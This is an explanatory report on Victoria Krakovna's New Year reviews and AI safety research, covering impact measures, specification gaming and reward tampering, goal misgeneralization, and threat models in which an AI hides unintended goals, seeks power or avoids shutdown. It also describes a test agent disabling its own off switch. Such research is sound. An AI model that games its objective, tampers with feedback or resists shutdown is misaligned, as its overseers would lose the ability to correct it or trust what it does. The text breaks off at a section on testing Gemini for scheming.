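# Victoria Krakovna's yearly New Year reviews of research and goals

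## What the yearly reviews are and what they record

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist in AI safety at Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. Around each New Year, Krakovna publishes a review of the past year on a personal blog. The reviews cover research, experiments with productivity and progress on earlier goals, and list new goals for the coming year.

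Krakovna came to AI safety from mathematics. The Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna* page lists a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Elizabeth Lowell Putnam prize, an award in North America's main mathematics competition for undergraduates. Krakovna then earned a doctorate in statistics and machine learning at Harvard, with a thesis on interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. In a profile with the same title, Krakovna told the institute that the interest in AI safety began in graduate school, through the rationality community, a loose movement of people who try to reason better and often worry about the long-term future. This led Krakovna to co-found the institute in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Krakovna met AI researchers through organising its events, and this contact shifted the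 thesis toward machine learning.

Longterm Wiki's *Victoria Krakovna* reproduces a list of her papers from 2017 to 2025. The earlier papers are mostly about side effects (disruptions of the environment that an agent's task does not require) and agents that tamper with their own feedback. The later ones are mostly about power-seeking and tests of the most capable language models. Two of the 2024 papers came from projects in MATS, a programme in which established researchers mentor newcomers to the field.

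### The public reviews

The reviews' titles name the year just ended and the one beginning, as in "2018-19 New Year review". The text of the posts was unavailable at the time of writing, so this report does not list them by date or describe any single year's post in detail. Its account of Krakovna's work and goals is based instead on papers, forum posts and a 2026 essay about ten years of private notes.

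A series of yearly reviews can help researchers check their memory of what they intended, because goals written in January predate the outcome. Researchers who look back over a decade from memory tend to find that their work was heading where it ended up, and a list of goals from the time makes that harder to believe when it isn't true.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, writes a similar public review each year, and the one for 2025, *My AGI safety research*, is a fair example of checking a year's work against its plan. Byrnes had planned to apply the results of years of neuroscience research directly to the technical alignment problem, and reported having done so, but slowly. The previous year's research had felt like zipping down a street, while 2025's felt like "laboriously wading through mud, waist deep". The plan was fairly easy to keep because it committed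 Byrnes to a direction of work and not to a particular result. A goal of submitting a certain paper by June is easier to miss. In any review of this kind, the same person sets the goals and grades them, so how much a "met" tells the reader depends a good deal on how the goal was worded.

Yearly reviews are common in the rationality community and in effective altruism, an overlapping movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *New Year Review Resources*, a guide for people who want to write one, describes several templates. DavidNash (2022), in *EA Updates for February 2022*, credited the guide to Lynette Bye, a productivity coach. The classic template is Alex Vermeer's *8,760 Hours* (the number of hours in a year), which covers reviewing and planning twelve areas of life. Ben Todd's has the most questions and resources, and Bye found it more slanted toward start-ups and effective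 altruism than the others. Bye also recommends "Victoria Krakovna's life review" as an example or template because it felt "easier and more approachable" than some of the rest.

Bye may not have meant a New Year review, since a "life review" could also be a separate set of prompts that Krakovna wrote or filled in. If Bye did mean one of the yearly posts, then at least one person who advises others on goals for a living was using the series as a template, a different kind of reader from the audience for Krakovna's technical writing. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, linked to Krakovna's report on NIPS 2017, a large machine learning conference, and quoted the impression that "near-term AI safety is now mainstream". People in the field were evidently following Krakovna's writing by then, but the link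 is not evidence that they read the reviews.

Krakovna has also taken part in a public review of an organisation's year and its achievements. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *FLI 2016*, released on 30 December 2016, Krakovna and seven colleagues discussed what had excited them most that year and what they were looking forward to in 2017.

Krakovna's comments on older forum posts are a more useful guide to how Krakovna assesses past work. One concerns a survey Krakovna ran of DeepMind's alignment researchers, which asked how far they agreed with a set of arguments about AI risk. Krakovna was glad to have run it and expected the pattern of agreement to still hold, but added that there was no way to really know without a rerun. Krakovna had also hoped that other groups would run the survey, and noted that this apparently hadn't happened, though a few people had asked for the template.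 Another comment revisits the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which Krakovna signed and later thought "a bit premature". These remarks are too short to support broad conclusions, but they record disappointed hopes and changes of mind as well as successes, as a yearly review should.

### The private notes

The 2026 essay draws on Krakovna's unpublished notes rather than the public posts. Krakovna photographed handwritten worksheets from various years between 2015 and 2026, added a document of annual and quarterly reviews from 2019 to 2026 and a timeline of events, and asked AI models to look for patterns. In a separate conversation, the models went through other notes, including coaching notes from 2022 to 2026 and notes from meetings with an accountability partner from 2024 to 2026. The essay contains Krakovna's summary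 of the patterns, two diagrams and the prompts.

The worksheets are sets of "Hamming questions", an exercise from the Center for Applied Rationality, known for its workshops on reasoning. The mathematician Richard Hamming asked what the most important problems in a person's field were, and the worksheets apply his question to a person's own life. They have prompts for the current bottleneck, for things the writer doesn't feel allowed to care about, and for whatever would "advance the plot". One prompt is about "pica", the medical word for a craving to eat things that aren't food, used here for things a person does as a poor substitute for what they need. Another is to complete the sentence "My life is fine except X".

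In some years Krakovna also turned the answers into a diagram. Krakovna told a commenter that the method was to place the problems around a circle on paper and draw lines between those that contributed to one another. The diagram often had a source, a problem that contributed to others but not the reverse, or a sink, where the effects collected. Krakovna was most interested in the loops, because weakening any one link weakens the whole loop.

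The New Year reviews cover what Krakovna set out to do and what came of it, while the worksheets are mostly about what was getting in the way. She wrote the reviews for readers, and any author leaves things out for readers. The worksheet answers had no audience for years, but outsiders can't check them as they can the public reviews. The essay is therefore decent evidence about recurring work habits and rather poor evidence about whether she met a given research goal in a given year.

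The private record is also uneven. Its written annual and quarterly reviews start in 2019, so the analysis of yearly patterns relied mainly on worksheets and occasional diagrams for 2015 to 2018. Krakovna had only a few diagrams from past years and asked the AI to draw one for every year from the sheets and notes. A diagram that a model drew in 2026 for a much earlier year is an interpretation, possibly a good one, of what Krakovna wrote then, so differences between it and a diagram Krakovna drew at the time could reflect who drew them.

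A smaller problem was that the models sometimes misread the handwriting. Krakovna corrected them and advised others to check the transcripts before going further. One of the two models Krakovna used, Anthropic's Fable, tended to compress its findings so much that they were hard to follow. Krakovna asked for simpler language and for tables with the answers to each question copied word for word. The tables are probably the best safeguard in the procedure, since they let Krakovna check a claimed pattern against the original words. An attempt a year or two earlier had gone less well, and the newer models were better at finding less obvious patterns. The commenter asked whether the method would work for other people. Krakovna thought it would work for many, and that the range of years mattered more than the number of notes.

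### Alignment, reward and reinforcement learning

The research in Krakovna's yearly accounts is mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Bye's guide gives an everyday example of a similar difficulty, in which someone resolves to read one book a week and then wants to listen to the 66-hour audiobook of *The Power Broker*. Doing so would break the goal as worded but still serve its purpose. Bye advises clients in this position to relax the wording and take a couple of extra weeks, which works because they know why they set the goal.

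A program trained by reinforcement learning has no such knowledge to fall back on unless training happens to supply it. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, which might be a video game or a simulated room. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the total reward it can expect over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so that the total, called the return, is

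$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the reward after the first step, $r_2$ the reward after the second, and so on, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In the simplest case the designer writes down a reward function, a rule that says how much reward each situation or action brings. Whatever the designer wanted but did not put into the numbers has no effect on the return.

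Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 on reaching a door and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One route takes four steps and crosses a flowerbed, and another takes six steps and goes around it. The short route has a return of $0.9^3$, about 0.73, and the long one $0.9^5$, about 0.59, so a well-trained robot will go through the flowers. The robot is working correctly, but the reward function leaves out the flowers. If the robot tramples them on its second step, the designer can fix this with a penalty above about 0.15, which after discounting outweighs the 0.14 that the short cut gains. This penalty is easy to calculate once somebody has thought of the flowers, but a real building also has wet paint, sleeping dogs and other people's parcels, and the designer would need a penalty for each.

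A 2020 paper by Krakovna and co-authors starts from the point that the designer of a reward function has to specify both what to do and what not to do. Richard Ngo, who worked mainly on the paper's engineering, quoted its abstract in *What is past, and passing, and to come?* (2020) and called the project Krakovna's "brainchild".

The same vocabulary applies, with some changes, to the language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Developers first train the model to predict text, then commonly use reinforcement learning to shape its behavior. The reward may come from people who rate its answers, from a second model trained to imitate those ratings, or from an automatic check, such as running code against its tests. Nobody has to list the flowerbeds in advance, because a rater can object to damage that no one foresaw. But raters can miss damage, and code can pass its tests without doing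 what the user wanted.

Reward also differs from the goal a system ends up with. The training process uses reward to adjust the agent, which may come out of training with some other aim that happened to earn the same reward. If every door in the robot's training building was red, "go to the door" and "go to the nearest red thing" would have earned the same reward, and the difference will only show in a building where the doors are blue.

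## Research from 2015 to 2021: side effects and flawed objectives

Krakovna's earliest research was about prediction and did not involve reward. One part of the thesis on interpretable models, finished in 2016, used Bayesian networks (diagrams of how variables depend on one another) to classify data and show which features and combinations of features mattered. Another part combined a recurrent neural network, then standard in speech recognition and translation, with a simpler statistical model. In one version, the simpler model made what predictions it could and a small neural network filled in the gaps, so less of the computation was hidden from inspection.

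After the doctorate, Krakovna joined DeepMind and worked on how to specify what an agent should do. Early work there included AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), a set of small test environments that Krakovna built with Jan Leike and six other DeepMind researchers. In a gridworld, the agent occupies one square of a board and moves one square at a time. Each environment has a reward that the agent learns from and a separate performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what the designer wanted. In the Box environment, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push the box aside. An agent that learns from the task reward alone always takes the shortest route.

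### Relative reachability

A penalty for cornered boxes would have the same limits as the one for the delivery robot's flowerbed. An impact measure is an attempt to cover every kind of damage with one general penalty on changing the environment more than necessary. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a total reward at each step of

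$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The state $s'$ is a baseline, a state of the world for comparison, and $d$ measures how far the actual state has moved from it. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so $\beta$ has to be small enough for the omelette to be worth the penalty on the eggs, yet large enough that saving a few steps is not worth a vase.

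If $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, which is an obvious choice, the penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action. An agent that has broken one vase therefore gets no further penalty for breaking more. This choice fails in the Box environment for the same reason. Both routes are irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box aside and then pushes it back ends up on the other side of it. The penalty is the same for both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one.

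Relative reachability looks at every state the agent might want to get to. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the best route takes and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. (If chance is involved, it is the expected value of that quantity.) Without discounting, $\gamma_r = 1$, and in a world without chance $R$ is simply 1 for states the agent can reach and 0 for the rest. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

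$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right of a room and can break a vase from either side, which gives four possible states. In the baseline, the robot is on the left, the vase is whole, and all four states are reachable. The robot then breaks the vase.

| State | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability after the break | Loss |
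|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 2, and dividing by four states gives a penalty of 0.5. Walking to the right has no penalty because the robot can walk back. With a discount factor of 0.9, and one step for each move or knock, the penalty is about 0.05 for walking and about 0.48 for breaking the vase, so the discounted version also slightly penalizes changes that the agent can undo.

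The penalty grows with the damage, but each further piece of damage adds less to it. In a room with many vases, and no discounting, each vase the agent breaks removes half of the states that were still reachable. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage is barely discouraged from doing more. Weights on the states could correct this, and Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning them from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others.

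### Interference and the choice of baseline

The baseline caused at least as much trouble as the measure. The natural candidate is the agent's starting state, but in a world that changes by itself, this gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and her co-authors called this interference and tested for it in an environment modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves along the belt toward a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square and can do so just as fast without touching the dish. With relative reachability and a starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the person has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it.

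An inaction baseline compares the current state of the world with the state it would be in if the agent had never done anything. This baseline removes this incentive, since the person eats the sushi in that world too, but it introduces another problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is moving toward the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty while the vase is intact. With the discounted versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

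The paper's 2019 revision addressed this problem with a stepwise baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then incurs a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change. To catch delayed damage, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, had used the same kind of baseline in attainable utility preservation, an impact measure that built on relative reachability. Turner's measure replaces the reachability of states with the amount of reward the agent could obtain under a range of reward functions.

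Both measures did well in the sushi, vase and box tests when combined with the stepwise baseline. With other baselines, a safety penalty could do worse than no penalty. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 with the vase on the belt. Relative reachability scored 0 in the restaurant with a starting-state baseline, and its discounted version scored 0 on the vase with an inaction baseline.

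In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled it when the penalty counted only losses of reachability or attainable reward. It did not do so when the penalty also counted gains, but such a penalty would discourage an agent from improving anything.

The stepwise baseline can miss side effects when doing nothing would be worse. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats doesn't count as a side effect by comparison. Computing the exact measure was also impractical for anything larger than a gridworld, since it needs the reachability of every state from every other.

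### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Relative reachability worked in small tests, but the choice to protect the average reachability of states was somewhat ad hoc. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, accepted at NeurIPS 2020, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. For example, a broken vase is a loss to anyone who later wants to put flowers in it.

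The agent earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state, and the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \, D(s) \sum_i F(i) \, V_i^*(s)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $V_i^*(s)$ is the value of that task from the current state under the best policy. If the goal is $N$ steps away, its value is $\gamma^N$, and a goal that has become impossible is worth 0. The factor $D(s)$ is the chance that the current task ends at this point: 1 in a final state and $1-\gamma$ before that. The experiments gave every state the same chance of being the next goal. Older methods that reward an agent for being able to undo its actions are the special case with a single future task, returning to the start.

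By itself, this reward brings interference back, because an agent rewarded for keeping sushi available for later tasks has a reason to take it from the person about to eat it. Krakovna and her co-authors formally defined an incentive to interfere as existing when, with the task reward removed and only the extra reward left, some policy earns more than the baseline policy (a default such as doing nothing).

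Their smallest example has two states, which can stand for uneaten and eaten sushi. The baseline policy lets the person eat. The alternative holds the sushi back, which keeps both states reachable. Holding it back earns more whenever

$$F(\text{uneaten}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten})$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the incentive to interfere goes away only if a future task that needs eaten sushi is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs uneaten sushi, so interference is the normal result here.

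The solution is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imaginary one $n'$, the value of the task in a world without chance is

$$\min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$$

If the person eats the sushi under the baseline policy, the imaginary agent can never reach a goal that requires the sushi, so the second term is 0 and the real agent gains nothing by saving it. If the vase survives under the baseline policy, the real agent still loses by breaking it. The authors proved that this removes the interference incentive in deterministic environments. They also proved that the incentives there are the same as under relative reachability, which gives that older formula a better justification than it first seemed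 to have. The proof does not extend to environments that involve chance, and the method requires someone to supply a sensible baseline policy.

The experiments used Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent learns the value of each action in each state. In this set, a stationary vase is on the shortest path, and the two "Soko-coin" puzzles have boxes between the agent and the coins it must collect. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes.

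| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
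| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward helped only with the vase, the one case where the agent could finish its task without doing anything irreversible. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so in the coin puzzles the agent lost the whole reward anyway and pushed the boxes around freely. The exact future-task method with a baseline made no mistakes, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle and reduced side effects from three per episode to about one, though the puzzle is far simpler than an ordinary kitchen.

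The 2020 paper also reversed the earlier advice about baselines. For example, an agent opens the door to leave the house, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next, so it has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the beginning. But in the earlier tests this kind of baseline had led agents to put the vase back on the belt, and the new experiments did not test for this offsetting. Krakovna was plainly aware of the difficulty, since she had published a forum post in July 2020 on the trade-off between desirable properties of baselines. An agent should undo some of its effects but not others, and a baseline alone doesn't distinguish between them.

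### Specification gaming and tampering with feedback

Impact measures were meant to help with objectives that leave something out. Krakovna also collected cases in which an agent found a loophole in its objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this behaviour as satisfying "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and compares it to a student copying another's homework to get the marks. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race.

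Krakovna published her list of such cases in April 2018 with 30 examples, most of them from existing lists by other people. Readers later contributed another 20 through a form. Krakovna put the examples into a common format, shortened some of the summaries and left out behaviour that was merely surprising. In a retrospective she estimated that all this had taken about ten hours, and she had not expected so many people to use the list. Tufts University's announcement of a talk by Krakovna, *Paradigms of AI alignment*, describes her as often best known for it.

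Krakovna thought the list had caught on partly because it was fun to read. It also helped in arguments, because people who hear of one example tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole, and that reply is harder to make after fifty examples. The list is good evidence that loopholes are common and hard to foresee, but it can't show how often they occur, because nobody submits examples of agents that behaved as intended.

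The examples also helped Krakovna separate two problems. The boat's designers had chosen the wrong thing to score. In the video game Qbert, the fault was in how the game implemented the score, and an agent found a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it millions of points. Krakovna counted this as reward tampering, but at the time she knew of no real example in which an agent had taken control of the channel that delivers its reward. She suspected that agents then had too few actions available. In August 2019 she published a classification of these problems as variants of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

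In 2020, Jonathan Uesato, Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers proposed decoupled approval, a defence against tampering. In ordinary training, the agent acts and then receives a rating of that action. If the action inflates the rating, say by altering the device that records it, the agent learns to tamper again. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Tampering may still inflate the rating, but the rating applies to the other action. Over many repetitions, every action gets the same boost on average, so training does not favour tampering.

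This works for a broad class of corruptions, and the researchers also got it to work in 3D simulations where tampering was possible. It would fail if the corruption depended on which action the agent asked about, for instance if a hacked device gave the highest rating only to questions about hacking. The supervisor also has to judge an action the agent has not taken, which requires foreseeing its consequences.

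In October 2021, Krakovna and co-authors published a post on a more abstract topic, applying definitions of optimization to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. An optimizing system, roughly, is one that keeps heading for the same outcome when something disturbs it. After readers raised objections, Krakovna and the co-authors found that if an empty board counts as such a system, so does every finite pattern, which Krakovna called "not very interesting". They corrected the post.

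### The verdict on impact measures

Turner, who had just finished a doctorate partly on impact measures, listed working on them for too long among the mistakes made along the way. Krakovna replied that she agreed they were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)", meaning the clarification of muddled concepts, and that she had moved on as well. Her reply dates from the summer of 2022, since it appears on her forum page between posts of 2 June and 12 August.

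Krakovna did not give reasons. Difficulty scaling up may have been one, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Turner had already made attainable utility preservation work in large, chaotic environments in 2020 by protecting the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated objective. Still, Turner was harsher than Krakovna in 2022, calling the method pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

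By October 2024 Turner had softened a little. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and agents trained in simulated games, but it had come from models that learn from human language. The old examples now seemed quaint to him, because a robot with a language model would know that its owner wanted the room clean and the vase intact. If it broke the vase, the cause would more likely be clumsiness. Turner still thought that impact measures might one day help make AI agents check with people before doing anything drastic, but he allowed that simply asking them to check might be enough.

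Turner's point about knowledge is persuasive, but knowing what people want does not guarantee acting on it. Since late 2024, there have been many publicised cases of flawed objectives being exploited by reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. These cases are a reason to keep worrying about bad specifications, but only a weak reason to return to counting reachable states, which nobody can do for a model with internet access. The phrase "Apart from deconfusion" also understates how useful the deconfusion was. The sushi experiments are a short and convincing demonstration that an agent told to leave the world as it found it might take away someone's food, whereas before this work it was easy to suppose that such an agent would be harmless.

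## Research from 2022 to 2026: threat models and tests for scheming

After her work on impact measures, Krakovna turned from designing remedies to studying how an advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe. Researchers call a detailed account of how this could happen a threat model, a term they borrowed from computer security. Krakovna spent much of 2022 and 2023 comparing and refining threat models. By 2025 she was helping to test existing AI models for the behavior predicted in the most worrying ones.

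### Goal misgeneralization

Krakovna's earlier work mostly dealt with faults in the objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines the problem of the robot and the red doors, where an agent learns the wrong goal even though the feedback is correct. In the main example, an agent built by another team has to visit coloured spheres in a 3D landscape, in an order that changes every time. During training, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

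The researchers then swapped in an "anti-expert", a bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and kept collecting penalties. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to stop and explore. Nobody had rewarded it for following a partner, but during training "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in order" had led to the same behaviour.

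When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that is stuck or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1 here, while one that follows the anti-expert scores well below zero, so an agent that stays competent can do more damage than one that stops working.

The paper's definition depends on this difference. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without that tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

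More varied training can help. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small gridworld where they collected apples and used shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had seen boards without monsters and behaved properly. But someone has to notice which situations are missing from the training, and that is hard to do in advance.

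In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna rated the evidence for goal misgeneralization as weaker than that for specification gaming, which had more than 70 empirical examples by then. She noted that the known cases of goal misgeneralization were only behavioural. The anti-expert experiment shows what the agent does, but nobody has shown that the agent has a goal of following.

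### The team's threat model

Also in 2022, DeepMind's safety team reviewed the published threat models and sorted them by two features. One was the technical cause, either specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. The team classified a failure as specification gaming if any of the training feedback was bad. It acknowledged that under this strict rule, one bad rating among millions would be enough, even if that rating made no difference to the outcome.

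The other feature was the path to disaster. On one path, a system with unintended goals seeks power, because power makes almost any goal easier to reach. On the other, many AI systems interact in ways that people depend on and can't easily stop.

Five of the threat models combined the two technical causes with the power-seeking path, as did the team's own consensus model. In that model, training produces a capable system with a goal its designers didn't intend. The system conceals this, and people fail to notice or intervene in time. In talks, Krakovna shortens the model to "SG + GMG → MAPS", where MAPS stands for misaligned power-seeking.

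One reader objected that the story was needlessly complicated. In the reader's view, disaster could happen without any system plotting it, because training on human ratings already rewards answers that fool the raters, and companies will hand much of the economy to AI for profit. A member of the team guessed in reply that catastrophes from misalignment were about 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. More persuasively, the team member added that if a system in some sense knows its designers would object, researchers can look for ways to access that knowledge. The simpler story may well be more likely than this guess implies, but it gives researchers less to test.

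In January 2024 Krakovna still endorsed the categories and the team's threat model. She would have added one newer proposal, "deep deceptiveness", the idea that honesty is hard to train for because it is hard to separate from general ability.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed a more abrupt scenario, the "sharp left turn". Krakovna found the original description vague, and her colleagues each read it differently. That was a practical problem, because a team that thought the scenario likely would want to change its research. She and her co-authors therefore broke it into claims that people could accept or reject separately:

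1. An AI system's capabilities generalize far beyond its training, in many domains at once and in a sudden jump.
2. The alignment techniques that worked before the jump stop working.
3. People fail to intervene, whether by spotting the jump in advance, halting the training or coordinating on safety standards.

In January 2024, Krakovna still stood by this breakdown and thought writing it had helped her understand the scenario "better (or at all)". She wished the post had connected it to the team's own threat model, which requires capabilities to generalize far and people to fail to intervene, but doesn't require the jump to be sudden or to happen everywhere at once. It also requires only a weak form of the second claim, that some technique fails, such as a tool for reading a model's internals that misses deceptive reasoning. She expected most such failures to happen for reasons other than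 the technique being fundamentally unfit for more powerful systems.

Whether capabilities jump suddenly matters a good deal for DeepMind's plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), to which Krakovna was a core contributor, assumes that capabilities won't leap when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. If so, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and find the flaws before the stakes get too high. If Soares is right about the jump, passing the last test before it might be little evidence that the methods will work afterward.

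### Can power-seeking be predicted?

The power-seeking step needs its own argument. Alex Turner had proved that, for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open and so to seek power. But a trained agent may not follow the best policy for any reward function, and training does not choose goals at random. In 2023 Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to address part of this problem by considering all the goals compatible with an agent's training.

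A simplified case shows the reasoning. Suppose a trained agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training. It can let people shut it down, or avoid this and choose one of $n$ other outcomes. All of these outcomes are new to it, so the training rewards place no constraint on how its goal ranks them. Swap the values of any two outcomes, and the resulting goal fits the training equally well. If every ranking is equally likely, shutdown comes first in one case out of $n+1$, so

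$$P(\text{agent avoids shutdown}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The probability that the agent will choose an outcome other than shutdown is 75% if there are three such outcomes and 99% if there are 99. We can't tell from this which outcome it will choose.

Critics pointed out that the set of compatible goals does not predict how a neural network will generalize. Krakovna agreed, but replied that the claim was only that power-seeking could be predictable even where the particular goal was not. She also clarified that the "goal" could be an implicit representation of features the agent favours, rather than a stored reward function.

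The argument's weak point is its assumption that every ranking is equally likely. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about machines and off switches, and developers also train them on how to respond to correction, so the argument works best for an agent in unfamiliar circumstances. Krakovna told AI Impacts that the evidence for power-seeking was quite uncertain, that power-seeking was hard to tell apart from rational action, and that current systems were not goal-directed enough to show it. Longterm Wiki lists a 2024 MATS project with Krakovna on how stable the absence of power-seeking is.

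She nevertheless found the theory useful for persuading colleagues. David Silver, a prominent reinforcement learning researcher, proposed some alignment ideas to her team that she expected would fail because of power-seeking, so she pointed him to Turner's paper on optimal policies. She wrote that there was some chance he would look at a NeurIPS paper and basically none that he would read a forum post. When Turner later objected to how she had summarized his work in a talk, she apologized and asked for a better sentence.

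### The survey on AGI ruin

In 2022, Krakovna surveyed DeepMind's alignment researchers on the "AGI ruin" arguments, a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had published the list that year.

The respondents disagreed most with the idea of a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that stops everyone from launching an unaligned system. Yudkowsky's institute generally believed that only a group with its own AGI could take such a step. Krakovna thought this was a risky and bad idea. She preferred many smaller measures, including cooperation between companies, which she thought was especially feasible among Western ones.

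She largely accepted another argument on the list, that an AI that can find creative solutions to hard problems can also find creative solutions that nobody wants. She compared this to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a game of Go and which no human expert would have considered. But she doubted that the internet contains workable plans for disempowering humanity, so a model would have to go well beyond its training data to produce one.

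In January 2024 Krakovna went back to four of the questions that had divided people.

| Question | Her view in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Is global cooperation too hard without powerful new technology? | Somewhat more optimistic than a year before, after progress on governance |
| Will developers know how capable their models are? | Some progress on tests, but their accuracy remained to be seen |
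| Will AI be useful for alignment before it is good at deception? | So far yes, though this could change |
| Is single-minded pursuit of outcomes hard to avoid? | Language models seemed surprisingly free of it for their level of ability |

She thought the team might have come to disagree somewhat more with the list since 2022. She also wanted a future version to ask separately whether people agreed with a statement and whether they agreed with its implications for risk. That would be an improvement, since someone can accept that AI will produce unwelcome creative solutions and still expect developers to catch them.

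The last row of the table relates to Krakovna's main doubt about the team's threat model. Deceptive alignment, or scheming, requires a system that pursues a goal persistently enough to hide it, and she remained unsure how likely this was to arise in language models compared with other sources of risk. She told AI Impacts that there was no convincing evidence so far that these models were goal-directed, though a model that can imitate people can imitate people with goals.

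In the same interview, she still put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10%, with misaligned power-seeking as the central threat. She attributed roughly 60% of her view to conceptual arguments and 40% to empirical examples. Rohin Shah, who leads the DeepMind team, told Robert Wiblin that no particularly compelling argument shows that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but that the suggestive arguments justify a lot of work on prevention. Because so much of the case is still conceptual, a good experiment on scheming would be more useful than another refinement of the threat model.

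### Testing Gemini for scheming

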